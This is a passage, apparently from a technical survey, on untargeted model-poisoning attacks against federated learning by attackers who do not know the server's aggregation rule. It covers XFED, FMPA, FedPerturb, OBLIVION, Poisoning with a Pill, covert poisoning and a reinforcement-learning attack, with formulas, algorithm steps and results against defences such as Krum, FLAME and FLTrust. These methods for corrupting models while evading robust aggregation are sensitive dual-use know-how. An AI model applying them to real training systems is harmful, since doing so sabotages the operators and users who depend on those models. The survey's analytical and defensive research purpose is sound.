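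The formula treats increases and decreases differently, which looks unintended. If the same five changes were negative, the median would be −0.11 and s would be −0.11 + 0.04 = −0.07. The parameter would contribute less than half as much to γ, even though it moved by the same amounts.

The choice of λ comes from a standard test that treats values more than 3.5 standard deviations from the median as outliers. For a bell curve, one standard deviation is about 1.48 MADs, so λ can be at most 5.19. Mouri and colleagues use 4, or about 2.7 standard deviations.

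### When global changes are a poor guide

The method assumes that after enough rounds, distances between honest updates are comparable to distances between successive global models. Mouri and colleagues justify this by arguing that larger or more scattered honest updates produce larger global changes. That is reasonable for larger updates but not for more scattered ones, because differences between clients cancel out when their updates are averaged.

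In the two worked examples for Min-Max, plain averaging produces the same global change, (1, 0), but the largest distance between two honest updates is 0.57 in the first and 4 in the second. An attacker who sees only the global model cannot tell the two cases apart.

The relationship between the global model's change and the distance between client updates also shifts during training. Early on, clients tend to agree about the direction, so the global change can be longer than the distance between any two updates. Near convergence, updates may be mostly random noise. Averaging n independent noise vectors divides their length by √n, while the distance between two such vectors is √2 times the length of either. Distances between client updates are then √(2n) times the global change, or about 14 times with 100 clients. With non-IID data the ratio can be even larger, since client updates may keep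 pointing in different directions while the global model hardly changes.

XFED partly compensates for this by setting every parameter to its upper limit at once. If the global changes are mostly noise, λ = 4 makes γ about 2.7 times as long as a typical global change. That length would be extreme for a global change but ordinary for the distance between the updates of two of 100 clients. Near convergence, the estimate should therefore be too small rather than too large. It is most likely to be too large early in training, when clients' updates are still similar.

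The median also protects the estimate from unusual rounds only while those rounds are a minority. If the malicious clients attack in every round, this soon affects all the stored changes.

A more basic problem in cross-device systems is that a client may rarely hold two successive global models. In *XFED*, the server broadcasts each global model to all clients, but in practice a client may receive the model only when the server selects it. If the server selects 1% of clients per round for 500 rounds, a client takes part about five times and has about a 5% chance of ever being selected twice in a row. The client could divide the change between two non-successive models by the number of rounds between them, as the 2018 attack does, but XFED doesn't include this step.

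### XFED's impact by defence

Mouri and colleagues tested XFED on six datasets: MNIST, EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, Purchase and HAR, which contains phone sensor readings from 30 people doing activities such as walking and sitting. In the main tests, 20% of clients were malicious. Most experiments were cross-silo, but EMNIST and Purchase also had cross-device versions with 50,000 and 10,000 clients respectively. In these versions, the server selected 1% of clients per round.

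Clipped Clustering shortens long updates, sorts the updates into two clusters and averages the larger one. SignGuard clusters clients by the shares of positive, negative and zero entries in their updates. FreqFed checks for unusual frequency patterns, and FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates are too similar to each other.

The table gives the attack impact of XFED with the inverse unit vector, in percentage points. Attack impact here is the drop in average accuracy over the last 10% of rounds, which is probably larger than the drop in the best model's accuracy.

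| Defence | MNIST | Purchase | CIFAR-10 | HAR | Purchase, cross-device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 81.4 | 67.5 | 76.5 | 60.1 | 70.7 |
| Median | 12.2 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 12.2 | 44.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 43.4 | 51.2 | 15.5 | 61.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 17.5 | 21.9 | 10.5 | 40.2 |
| Clipped Clustering | 80.1 | 68.9 | 63.2 | 44.3 | 70.8 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 68.0 | 28.4 | 44.4 | 72.8 |
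| FreqFed | 80.9 | 68.3 | 29.9 | 51.3 | 71.2 |
| FoolsGold | 36.1 | 56.0 | 53.6 | 6.8 | 10.6 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 52.9 | 67.5 | 56.2 | 71.0 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

Accuracy without an attack was 93% to 95% on MNIST and 72% to 75% on Purchase. Among aggregation rules other than plain averaging, the attack reduced MNIST accuracy least under FLTrust, by 7.35 points, and most under SignGuard, by 81.18 points, leaving the model only slightly better than random guessing.

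FLTrust was the only consistently effective defence, with an impact below 9 points on every dataset, but it needs a representative server dataset. When 90% of that dataset came from one class, accuracy on Purchase fell from 74% to 60% even without an attack, and XFED's impact rose from 9 to 17 points. Multi-Krum came second in the cross-silo tests but did much worse in the cross-device test, where some rounds will have contained more malicious clients than the rule allows for.

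Sophisticated defences such as FLAME often did worse than the median. Mouri and colleagues explain that XFED's updates do not look like outliers, so defences that accept or reject whole updates let them through, while coordinate-wise rules still trim some of their values.

Their notation suggests a more specific explanation. The text describes the inverse unit vector as the reverse of the client's honest update, but the formulas define that "update" as the client's whole local model. Taken literally, the malicious client scales its entire model down towards zero, which changes neither the model's direction nor the signs of its parameters. FLAME, as originally designed, clusters models by the angle between them, and SignGuard counts signs, so neither would detect the change. The inverse sign does change the model's direction, and on MNIST its impact against FLAME was only 3.4 points, compared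 with 79.2 for the inverse unit vector.

The literal reading also makes the result for plain averaging easier to understand. If XFED reversed updates, 20% of clients could push the model backwards only if γ exceeded about five times the length of an honest update, which seems unlikely. Shrinking the model would instead push it in nearly the same direction every round, much like MPAF with an all-zero base model. If this is right, XFED's success owes much to its choice of direction and is weaker evidence of how well global changes reveal the spread of honest updates.

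The scaling factor does matter, though not its exact value. On MNIST, the impact was fairly stable for λ between 3 and 7, but extreme values made the attack much weaker:

| Defence | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 24.6 | 81.4 | 10 |
| Multi-Krum | 4.1 | 12.5 | 1.2 |
| SignGuard | 23.5 | 81.2 | 4.5 |
| FLAME | 34.2 | 79.2 | 2.4 |

The drop at λ = 100 makes sense for defences that reject outliers, but not for plain averaging, which rejects nothing. The 10 may be the remaining accuracy, which would be random guessing, rather than the attack impact. Results were similar with anywhere from 4 to 36 stored global changes.

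XFED also worked with fewer malicious clients. On MNIST, 5% malicious clients were enough to break Clipped Clustering, SignGuard, FoolsGold, FLAME and FreqFed. In the cross-device test on Purchase, the attack's impact under SignGuard was 22 points with 5% malicious clients and 73 points with 20%.

### Predicting the next global model

*Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Flexible Model Poisoning Attack (FMPA), which predicts its starting point from past global models and sets its distance limit using honest training on the malicious clients. XFED instead uses past global models to set the distance limit and starts from the client's own training. FMPA's malicious clients have to coordinate because they pool their data and all send the same update. The attacker doesn't know the aggregation rule or see the honest clients' updates.

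The prediction uses double exponential smoothing, a simple forecasting method that follows both the level of a series and its trend. For each parameter, the attacker keeps two running averages:

a(t) = α·w(t) + (1 − α)·a(t−1)

b(t) = α·a(t) + (1 − α)·b(t−1)

ŵ(t+1) = [(2 − α)·a(t) − b(t)] / (1 − α)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the latest model receives. Suppose a parameter has been rising by 0.1 per round for a long time and has now reached 1.0. With α = 0.5, the first average lags one round behind, at 0.9, and the second lags two rounds behind, at 0.8. The forecast is (1.5 × 0.9 − 0.8)/0.5 = 1.1, which continues the trend exactly. The forecast will be worse if the parameter changes direction or moves randomly.

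The attacker then turns the predicted model into a bad one. Starting from ŵ(t+1), it trains a model on the malicious clients' data to minimise

λ·‖δ‖ + max(0, P_correct − P_other)

where δ is the change from the predicted model, P_correct is the probability the model gives to the right class and P_other is the highest probability it gives to any wrong class. The second term is zero once the model classifies an example wrongly, so the attacker gains nothing by making it more confidently wrong. Training stops when accuracy on held-out data falls to the level of random guessing.

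The last step limits how far the malicious update can be from the predicted global change, ŵ(t+1) − w(t). The malicious clients also train honestly, and the attacker sets the limit to the largest distance between any of the resulting updates and the predicted change. If the malicious update is further away than that, the attacker pulls it back. FMPA optimises the direction of the attack, whereas XFED chooses it in advance.

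Zhang, Yao and colleagues report attack impact as a percentage of the accuracy without an attack, which is converted here to percentage points. On CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious clients, FMPA reduced accuracy by 38 to 49 points under Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, the median, trimmed mean and AFA, but by only 8 points under divide-and-conquer, which tends to catch identical malicious updates. On MNIST, the reductions ranged from 2 to 20 points.

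The prediction itself seems to help. Zhang, Yao and colleagues compared it with starting from the current global model and from the average of the models that the malicious clients had trained honestly. The current global model always did poorly, and the average had no advantage when there were few malicious clients. The prediction gave the most stable results, which makes sense because its quality doesn't depend on how many clients the attacker controls.

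### Aiming for a chosen loss of accuracy

FMPA can also aim for a specific loss of accuracy, such as 5%. Someone running a competing service might prefer this, since a small loss is easy to miss. The attacker trains the predicted model only until its accuracy falls to the chosen level, which gives a target model w*. It then calculates the update that would make the server produce w*. With n clients, m of them malicious, and plain averaging, that update is

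g′ = ḡₘ + (n/m)·(w* − ŵ(t+1))

where ḡₘ is the mean honest update of the malicious clients. The factor n/m makes up for the honest clients' share of the average. If the attacker doesn't know this factor, it raises its guess each round and checks the effect on its own held-out data.

This version mostly worked under other rules in the original tests, though there was no particular reason to expect that, since it assumes plain averaging and drops the distance limit. Zhang, Yao and colleagues aimed for losses of 2.5%, 5% and 10% under nine rules, including plain averaging, and the actual loss was within 1% of the target in 22 of the 27 cases. The largest error was 3.29%, for a target of 10% under divide-and-conquer. Small targets probably help, because a slightly worse model can remain close to the honest one.

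FMPA gave much less control in a later test. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, ran it with 10% malicious clients and a target accuracy instead of a target loss. The resulting accuracy was sometimes close to the target, but at other times it was far above or below it.

| Dataset | Rule | Accuracy without attack | Target accuracy | Accuracy under FMPA |
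|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 64.2% | 50% | 48.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain averaging | 66.6% | 60% | 53.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Multi-Krum | 66.9% | 50% | 62.5% |
| MNIST | Median | 97.8% | 90% | 44.2% |
| MNIST | Multi-Krum | 98.0% | 80% | 25.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Bulyan | 55.8% | 35% | 3.1% |

Pan and colleagues were introducing a rival attack, although one of them had also worked on FMPA. They argue that FMPA has no mechanism to guarantee convergence to the target and needs a large share of malicious clients. The formula supports the second point. Halving the share from 20% to 10% doubles n/m from 5 to 10, so each malicious client must send a more extreme update to reach the same target, and a robust rule is more likely to reject it. That could explain the results above the target. The results far below it are harder to explain, particularly under the median, which doesn't let a small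 minority set the aggregate directly.

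## Changing only the most influential parameters

Most of the attacks described so far change every parameter a little. With the same limit on total distance, an attacker could instead change a few parameters a lot. This helps against an unknown rule if the rule evaluates updates by their overall distance, length or angle, and if the model's accuracy depends heavily on the few parameters the attacker picks.

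### Why a few large changes can go unnoticed

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) gave an early version of the argument in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*. The distance between two updates doesn't show whether they differ slightly in every parameter or greatly in one.

Suppose a model has a million parameters, and an honest update typically differs from the honest mean by 0.01 in each. Its distance from the mean is then about 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10. A malicious client takes its honest update and adds 3 to a single parameter, which is 300 times the normal variation. The distance becomes

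√(10² + 3²) ≈ 10.44

or about 4% more than before. If the client had spread a change of the same length evenly over all the parameters, each would have moved by only 0.003.

Whether the large change does any damage depends on the parameter. For each class, a classifier has an output bias, a number it adds to that class's score whatever the input. Adding 3 to one class's bias multiplies the odds of that class against any other by e³ ≈ 20. If Krum selected this update, the new global model would assign many more inputs to that class, and repeating the attack a few times could make it assign nearly all of them.

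The attack of El Mhamdi and colleagues starts from the honest mean, so it can use the whole allowed distance to change one parameter. In the example, it could change that parameter by about 10. The possible change grows with the square root of the number of parameters, which makes large models more vulnerable.

The argument doesn't apply to the median and trimmed mean, where moving a value further outside the honest range has no extra effect. El Mhamdi and colleagues designed Bulyan to add this protection to rules that select whole updates. The argument is also weaker for small models, where a few parameters make up a larger share of the update. It doesn't cover servers that test each update's effect on accuracy.

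*Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2024) describes a single attack meant to get past both kinds of rule. The attacker uses a network-pruning method to find sensitive weights, makes targeted changes to them, and adds a slow shift that builds up over many rounds.

### FedPerturb

*FedPerturb* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) chooses parameters by their place in the network, without measuring their importance. If the model has no batch normalisation layers, the attacker targets the biases of the last layer (ten biases in a ten-class model). If it has such layers, the attacker targets weights in the convolutional layers just before them. Each round, the attacker picks one of the last few convolutional layers at random and takes the 2% of its kernels (small blocks of weights) with the largest norms. In ResNet18, a common image classifier, this is less than 0.5%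 of all parameters.

The malicious clients train honestly and average their updates over the chosen parameters, which gives a vector μ. Each client then replaces its own values for those parameters with −c·μ and leaves the rest of its honest update alone. The scaling factor is

c = √((S·N)² − (N² − N_T²)) / N_T

where N is the length of the client's honest update and N_T is the length of μ. This makes the malicious update about S times as long as the honest one. Jin and colleagues use S = 1.5.

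Batch normalisation layers make c much larger. They rescale their inputs and keep a running mean and variance of them, which clients send along with the weights. In ResNet18, including these statistics increases the length of the first update from about 20 to about 400. If N_T is 0.5, this raises c from about 45 to 894. The effect also compounds, because larger weights increase the variance, which lengthens the next update and permits a larger c. In one test, the length of the running variance in the attacked part of the network grew from 34 to 3,389.

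The attacker doesn't need to know the aggregation rule or see honest clients' updates, but the malicious clients need data and have to pool their results. For models with batch normalisation, the attack also benefits if the server includes the running statistics when it measures an update's length. The server could remove most of this benefit by checking those statistics separately.

The attack changes few parameters, but the changes are large. With S = 1.5, the altered parameters account for more than half of the update's squared length, and the update is rotated about 48° from the honest original. That rotation alone would lead FLTrust to give the update less weight, but not to exclude it.

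Jin and colleagues tested the attack with 50 clients and IID data. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10. Centered Clipping, one of the defences, limits how far each update can be from a reference such as the previous aggregate.

| Defence | ResNet18, no attack | ResNet18, 20% malicious | ResNet18, 2% malicious | AlexNet, no attack | AlexNet, 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 87.9 | 16.4 | 13.0 | 69.4 | 37.3 |
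| Median | 87.4 | 87.7 | not tested | 68.3 | 68.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 87.3 | 32.0 | not tested | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| SignGuard | 86.8 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 68.9 | 47.3 |
| Divide-and-conquer | 88.0 | 10.1 | 60.5 | 69.0 | 34.2 |
| Centered Clipping | 88.1 | 10.0 | 38.3 | 69.6 | 11.4 |
| FLAME | 86.6 | 34.4 | 87.1 | 69.0 | 66.7 |
| FLTrust | 87.4 | 10.0 | 86.5 | 69.1 | 67.7 |

In every ResNet18 test where accuracy fell, training diverged before the end. The median held completely, as the argument predicts.

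With 50 clients, 2% is a single malicious client, but the result is specific to ResNet18. FLAME and FLTrust still withstood the attack with one malicious client, although FLTrust failed with two. On VGG11-BN, another network with batch normalisation, one malicious client had no noticeable effect under any of the six rules tested, including plain averaging. On a network with only 37,000 parameters, FLAME withstood the attack even with 20% malicious clients. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the network's size, since altering even a few parameters noticeably changes the direction of an update with so few parameters.

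### OBLIVION

*OBLIVION* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) measures each weight's importance directly and redirects an existing attack toward the most important weights. The name refers to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on something new. A known method for preventing this protects the same weights that OBLIVION changes.

The attacker trains the global model on the malicious clients' data until it converges, then scores each weight w by the second derivative of the loss:

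I_w = ∂²L/∂w²

Near a minimum, changing a weight by δ raises the loss by roughly ½·I_w·δ², where I_w is the weight's score. A change of 0.1 adds about 0.05 to the loss if the score is 10, and about 0.01 if it is 2. *EnCAgg* (2026) describes Fed-IMP, which selects weights by Fisher information, a closely related measure.

The highest-scoring fraction of weights, usually 10%, gets a priority of 2 and the rest usually get 0. The attacker multiplies each entry of the base attack's perturbation direction by the matching weight's priority, then sets the scaling factor using the base attack's usual method. With Min-Max, changing only a tenth of the weights allows each to move roughly three times as far within the same limit.

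OBLIVION also smooths the attack over time. In place of the current estimate of the honest update, b(t), the attacker uses

b̃(t) = β·b(t) + (1 − β)·b̃(t−1)

and it smooths the finished malicious update in the same way. The weight β is 0.7 if the server has selected more than six malicious clients in the round and 0.3 otherwise. Six is the expected number in the experiments, where the server selects 30 clients per round and 20% of all clients are malicious. When few malicious clients take part, the attacker has less data for its current estimate and relies more on earlier rounds.

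The attacker knows neither the aggregation rule nor the honest clients' updates, but the malicious clients must share their data, at least to compute the importance scores. In their experiments, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues computed these scores once, in the initial round, to save time.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues added OBLIVION to A Little Is Enough, Min-Max and Min-Sum on three non-IID datasets, with Multi-Krum, trimmed mean, the median and AFA as defences. Accuracy was lower than under the base attack alone in all 36 combinations. Averaged over the four defences, the reduction was between 3.5 and 8.1 percentage points for each base attack and dataset, except for A Little Is Enough on FEMNIST, where it was 19.5. That average includes the largest single reduction, from 69.0% to 29.8% under Multi-Krum. They don't report accuracy without any attack, so the total attack impact is unclear.

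On Purchase, choosing important weights reduced accuracy by an average of 3.8 points on its own, compared with 5.9 for smoothing alone and 6.4 for both together. Choosing weights added less than 1 point to each base attack against Multi-Krum, even though Multi-Krum evaluates whole updates and should be a good target for sparse changes. It added 2 to 7 points against trimmed mean and the median.

The best fraction of weights also depended on the rule. The next table gives accuracy on Purchase under Min-Max, in per cent.

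| Attack | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum | AFA | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Max alone | 36.2 | 59.8 | 62.2 | 26.2 |
| With OBLIVION, 10% of weights | 29.5 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 22.3 |
| With OBLIVION, 30% of weights | 30.3 | 50.1 | 49.6 | 24.7 |
| With OBLIVION, 50% of weights | 37.2 | 52.3 | 56.0 | 26.0 |

An attacker who doesn't know the aggregation rule has to choose in advance what fraction of the parameters to change. Even 10% is much more than FedPerturb changes, so these results only loosely test the argument about sparse changes.

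### Poisoning with a Pill

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning with A Pill*, confine an existing attack to a narrow subnetwork, or pill, that runs from the model's input to its output. The pill has one neuron in each layer (or one channel in a convolutional layer), except in the last two layers, where it has one for each class. The attacker builds the malicious update as follows:

1. Pick a random neuron in the first layer. In each later layer, add the neuron with the largest sum of weights from the neurons already in the pill, or the top ten where the pill needs ten.
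2. Train the model for extra passes on the malicious clients' pooled data, run the existing attack on the result, and keep only the values inside the pill.
3. Insert those values into the average of the malicious clients' honest updates.
4. Push the weights that connect the pill to the rest of the network towards zero, so that other neurons don't dilute its effect.
5. Shrink the pill's values and enlarge the others until the update's angle to the average honest update looks normal, then rescale the whole update until its distance does too.

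In the network for Fashion-MNIST, the pill contains about 280 of 140,000 weights, or 0.2%. Judging by the layer sizes, step 4 affects another 15,000 or so, which brings the total to about 11% of the model.

The attacker doesn't need to know the aggregation rule or the honest clients' updates unless the base attack requires them. Guo and colleagues used four base attacks: sign-flipping (which reverses and enlarges the update), the Fang attacks on Krum and trimmed mean, and Min-Max. The next table gives the highest error rate, in per cent, that any of the four reached with IID data and 20% malicious clients. The Fashion-MNIST tests in this series didn't include divide-and-conquer or FLAME.

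| Defence | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, without pill | CIFAR-10, with pill | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, without pill | Fashion-MNIST, with pill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 48 | 89 | 85 | 11 | 94 | 74 |
| FLTrust | 48 | 54 | 89 | 11 | 11 | 58 |
| Multi-Krum | 50 | 58 | 92 | 11 | 43 | 76 |
| Bulyan | 46 | 56 | 77 | 11 | 33 | 42 |
| Median | 55 | 62 | 80 | 12 | 18 | 58 |
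| Trimmed mean | 45 | 51 | 69 | 11 | 22 | 31 |
| Divide-and-conquer | 44 | 51 | 54 | – | – | – |
| FLDetector | 49 | 80 | 90 | 12 | 83 | 78 |
| FLAME | 49 | 52 | 87 | – | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, the pill increased the error in 71 of 72 combinations of base attack, defence and data distribution, by an average of 29 percentage points. With 10% malicious clients on Fashion-MNIST, the average increase was 14 points on IID data.

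These numbers somewhat overstate the attack's strength, because Guo and colleagues tried six schedules for choosing a new pill during training and reported the best result for each case. An attacker who doesn't know the aggregation rule would have to choose a schedule without seeing the results. Confining an attack to the pill can also weaken it if the original attack already works. On MNIST with Bulyan, adding the pill to Min-Max lowered the error from 73% to 27%.

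Guo and colleagues also built pills from the least important neurons. These did more damage than the original attacks in 41 of 56 cases, but less than pills from important neurons in the same number of cases. Choosing influential parameters therefore helps, but much of the gain seems to come from confining the attack and disguising the update. The disguise matters against Multi-Krum, where sign-flipping with a pill raised the error on Fashion-MNIST to 76% with both adjustments from step 5, but to only 22% with the distance adjustment alone and 12% with the angle adjustment alone. Against the median, leaving out the distance adjustment made the attack stronger, raising the error from 52% to 90%.

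### Gains over existing attacks and the defences that held

FedPerturb is a complete attack with its own direction and scaling factor. OBLIVION and the pill each need a base attack, and their gains depend on how well that attack already works. OBLIVION mostly makes moderately successful attacks a few points stronger. The pill can make an attack work even if it fails completely on its own. For example, sign-flipping against Multi-Krum without the pill gave the same error as no attack.

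No defence tested against both FedPerturb and the pill stopped both in every test. The median always stopped FedPerturb but did not stop the pill. This may be because FedPerturb relies on a few extreme values, which the median ignores, while the pill's smaller changes can accumulate over many rounds. Divide-and-conquer was the best defence against the pill on CIFAR-10, but FedPerturb defeated it on ResNet18 and AlexNet.

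On MNIST, FLTrust kept the error at 11% or less under all four attacks with a pill, but on CIFAR-10 the error reached 89%. Guo and colleagues also tried a version called DSTrust, which divides the cosine similarity between each client's update and the server's update by the distance between them. On IID Fashion-MNIST, DSTrust kept the error at 17% or less for three of the base attacks with a pill, but the error still reached 63% under the Fang attack on trimmed mean.

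Guo and colleagues say that checking every parameter separately would take too much computation in practice. Some defences instead inspect parts of an update. For example, Özfatura and colleagues describe GAS as splitting each update into smaller vectors before looking for outliers.

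## Adjusting the attack to the model the server returns

Most of the attacks described so far send malicious updates without checking what the server did with them. PoisonedFL does check, but its sign-matching test produces only a yes-or-no result about the last 50 rounds. The latest change in the global model is more informative because it is the hidden rule's output for a set of updates that includes the attacker's own.

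### A black box with one query per round

Finding the best input to a function that one can evaluate but not inspect is a standard problem called black-box optimisation. The usual methods change an input slightly, observe how the output changes, and repeat this many times. Several features of federated learning make this harder.

The attacker gets at most one evaluation per round, and only if the server selects a malicious client. For a model with a million parameters, measuring the response to each one separately would take a million evaluations, but training lasts hundreds or thousands of rounds. Each evaluation is also a real attack, so if it fails, the attacker loses a round and gives the server another suspicious update to examine.

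The function also changes between evaluations, because the honest clients train again from a new global model. In the one-parameter example, the honest values were 1, 2, 3.1 and 4.3, and Krum returned 4 when the attacker sent 4. If the honest values in the next round are 0.3, 0.9, 1.4 and 2.1 and the attacker sends 4 again, Krum returns 0.9. The attacker sees only that the same value worked once and then failed, and can't tell whether the rule changed or the honest values did. Repeating the query doesn't help, because the attacker can't keep the honest values fixed.

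Adjusting the attack is in one respect easier than many black-box problems, because the server returns a value for every parameter instead of a single score. If Krum selects a malicious client's model, for example, the attacker can recognise that model when the server returns it.

### Covert model poisoning when the rule is known

Wei, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Covert Model Poisoning Against Federated Learning*, give the attacker a model w* that it would like the server to end up with. In each round, the attacker solves

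minimise ‖w(t) − w*‖²

subject to w(t) being the output of the aggregation rule. More generally, the attacker can minimise any loss of its own, such as the error on wrongly labelled data.

With plain averaging, an attacker who knows the honest models can make the server's average exactly w*. Krum allows no such direct solution, so the attacker searches:

1. Start from the current global model.
2. Take a gradient step that lowers the attacker's loss, which gives a candidate malicious model.
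3. Give the other malicious clients copies of the candidate, each with a little random noise.
4. Run Krum on these models together with the honest models that the attacker knows. If Krum doesn't select the candidate, undo the step and make the next one smaller.
5. Repeat until the step size is negligible.

The Fang attack on Krum also checks candidates by running the rule, but all its candidates lie on one fixed line. Here the attacker recomputes the direction after every accepted step, which takes longer but finds more damaging models. In a test with a simple classifier that separates odd from even MNIST digits, with IID data and access to the honest models, this search raised the error to 42.5%, and the Fang attack raised it to 28.7%. Without that access, the error rates were 22.2% and 16.9%. Random noise gave 15.5%.

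In another version, Wei and colleagues cut the computing time by 73% by replacing Krum with a limit on the candidate's total distance from its nearest honest models.

### The blind version

An attacker who doesn't know the rule can't carry out step 4. The blind algorithm replaces the simulated check with the server's real response, once per round:

1. Receive the new global model w(t) and measure its distance from the malicious model sent in the last round.
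2. If the distance is at most a threshold ξ, treat the last attack as accepted and multiply the step size η by a factor λ. Otherwise, divide η by λ.
3. Take one gradient step of size η from w(t) towards lower loss on the malicious clients' data, with the labels changed to the ones the attacker wants.
4. Send the result from one malicious client and slightly noisy copies from the others.

Wei and colleagues intend the step size η to grow after a success, which requires λ to be greater than 1. Unlike PoisonedFL's scaling factor, η can rise again after a fall. One success and one failure cancel out, so η settles where the test passes about half the time. The attacker therefore keeps probing the limit and repeatedly exceeds it.

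The test suits Krum well, because Krum returns one client's model. If that client is malicious, the distance is zero or about as small as the added noise. The test is less meaningful for rules that combine models. Under plain averaging with 20% malicious clients, the returned model lies 80% of the way from the malicious model to the honest mean, even though the server has fully included the malicious model. The attacker would mistake the large distance for a rejection and hold back unnecessarily. The attacker could also mistake a rejection for acceptance, because if η is very small, the malicious model will be within ξ of almost any new global model, including one that excludes it. The test therefore depends heavily on ξ, and Wei and colleagues don't explain how to choose it.

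Their main experiments use MNIST, a small neural network and 50 clients with moderately non-IID data. In these targeted attacks, the attacker wants the model to label each digit as the one below it, and 0 as 9. "Attacker's accuracy" is the share of test images that receive the label the attacker wants. The table gives the results under Krum.

| Attacker knows | Malicious clients | Rounds | Attacker's accuracy |
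|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and all honest models | 20% | 50 | 90.4% |
| Rule only | 20% | 50 | 54.6% |
| Rule only | 20% | 70 | 70.0% |
| Neither | 20% | 300 | 75.7% |
| Neither | 16% | 300 | 40.4% |
| Neither | 12% | 300 | 11.6% |

The blind attack reached 76%, not far below the 90% of the first attacker, who knew the rule. But the first attacker also saw every honest model and needed only a sixth of the rounds. A fairer comparison is with the attacker who knew only the rule, who had reached 70% by round 70 and was still improving. Not knowing the rule may therefore mainly slow the attack down. The blind attack also depends heavily on the number of malicious clients. With six instead of ten, it did only a little better than simple label flipping, which reached 5%.

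Under trimmed mean, the blind attack reached 35% with IID data and 70% with the most uneven data. These results are better than the distance test would suggest, because trimmed mean doesn't return any single client's model.

Wei and colleagues tested untargeted attacks only when the attacker knew the aggregation rule. If attacker's accuracy covers all ten digits, a value of 76% means that at most 24% of images were labelled correctly, so the blind attack would also have severely damaged the model's general accuracy. However, this damage would be a side effect of a targeted attack, on one easy dataset. For untargeted attacks, they suggest maximising the honest clients' loss instead, but they don't test this with the blind algorithm.

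McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025), in *Stealth by Conformity*, use similar feedback in a backdoor attack called CHAMP. The attacker infers from the returned model whether the server accepted its last contribution, then puts more weight either on the backdoor or on resembling honest updates. They report an average increase of 47% in the backdoor's success rate against nine robust rules. The result doesn't carry over directly to attacks that aim to lower overall accuracy, because the attacker can check the model for a backdoor's specific behaviour, while a small loss of accuracy could have many causes.

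### Practising on a simulated server

If real rounds are too few to learn from, the attacker can practise on simulated ones. Li, Sun and Zheng (2022), in *Learning to Attack Federated Learning*, do this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. They describe the attacker's problem in three parts:

- The **state** is the current global model and the set of malicious clients that the server has selected.
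- The **action** is the set of updates those clients send.
- The **reward** is the increase in the global model's loss, L(w(t+1)) − L(w(t)), measured from one attack to the next.

The rewards over a whole run add up to the final loss minus the initial one, because the intermediate losses cancel. So the attacker can accept a small gain in one round if it leads to a worse model later. The Fang attack, by contrast, looks for the largest deviation in the current round.

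The attack has three phases, all of which take place during the real training. First, the malicious clients behave honestly and use the changes in the global model to reconstruct images resembling the honest clients' data. Next, the attacker builds a simulator in which simulated honest clients train on those images and a simulated server aggregates the results. The attacker uses the reinforcement learning algorithm TD3 to train a policy, a function from states to actions, in this simulator. Finally, the malicious clients apply the policy in the real system.

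A policy that chose every entry of an update would be too hard to learn for a large model. Li, Sun and Zheng therefore give it only the last hidden layer's parameters and the number of malicious clients selected, and let it choose up to three numbers. The malicious update is

g′ = γ·(w_E − w)

where w is the current global model and w_E is the model after E steps of gradient ascent on the attacker's loss. The policy chooses γ and E. A third number, λ, sets how much the ascent should favour directions that look honest. As in earlier attacks, ordinary gradients supply the direction and the search covers only a few unknowns, but here those unknowns can change with the state of the model.

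The main tests use 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, with 10 clients per round for 1,000 rounds. On MNIST, the learned attack began at round 100 and quickly reduced accuracy to about 10% under Krum. Under the median with norm clipping, it reduced accuracy to around 50% on average. The Fang attack did less damage in both cases, although it had access to the honest updates. In one run, the server happened to select five malicious clients around round 200, and accuracy dropped under every attack. Accuracy recovered rapidly under the other attacks but stayed low under the learned one, as one would expect from an attack that plans ahead. In a test with different numbers of malicious clients, the learned attack worked with 8 out of 100 but not with 7.

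Practicing in simulation takes a lot of computing. The attacker simulated 80,000 rounds for Krum and 40,000 for the clipped median, which took up to eight hours. Li, Sun and Zheng assume that a real round lasts 72 seconds, so the attacker finishes learning by round 400. For CIFAR-10, they skipped reconstructing images because it took too long, and learning the policy alone took about 20 hours. The attack still beat the alternatives using only the attacker's own data.

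Restricting the policy to a few numbers can also weaken the attack. On artificial data with a 28-parameter network and the clipped median, a policy that chose two numbers left accuracy at 88%, while one that chose all 28 entries reduced it to 69%, the lowest possible in that test.

### What the simulator assumes about the rule

In these experiments, the attacker knows the aggregation rule, the server's learning rate, the number of clients, the share selected per round and the number of rounds. The method can handle non-differentiable rules because the simulator only has to run the rule, but it can't handle rules the attacker doesn't know. Li, Sun and Zheng also tailor the permitted range of E to the rule, and for FLTrust they tailor the objective as well.

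The attack's success can also depend on whether the attacker has the server's private information. Against FLTrust on EMNIST, when the server's data was representative, the attack reduced accuracy to about 50% if the attacker had that data but had little effect otherwise.

Li, Sun and Zheng prove a limit on how much damage the attacker loses by practising on the wrong data. Over H attack steps, the loss in total reward is at most

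2Hεδ·[(L + L_v)·L_z·η + 2L]

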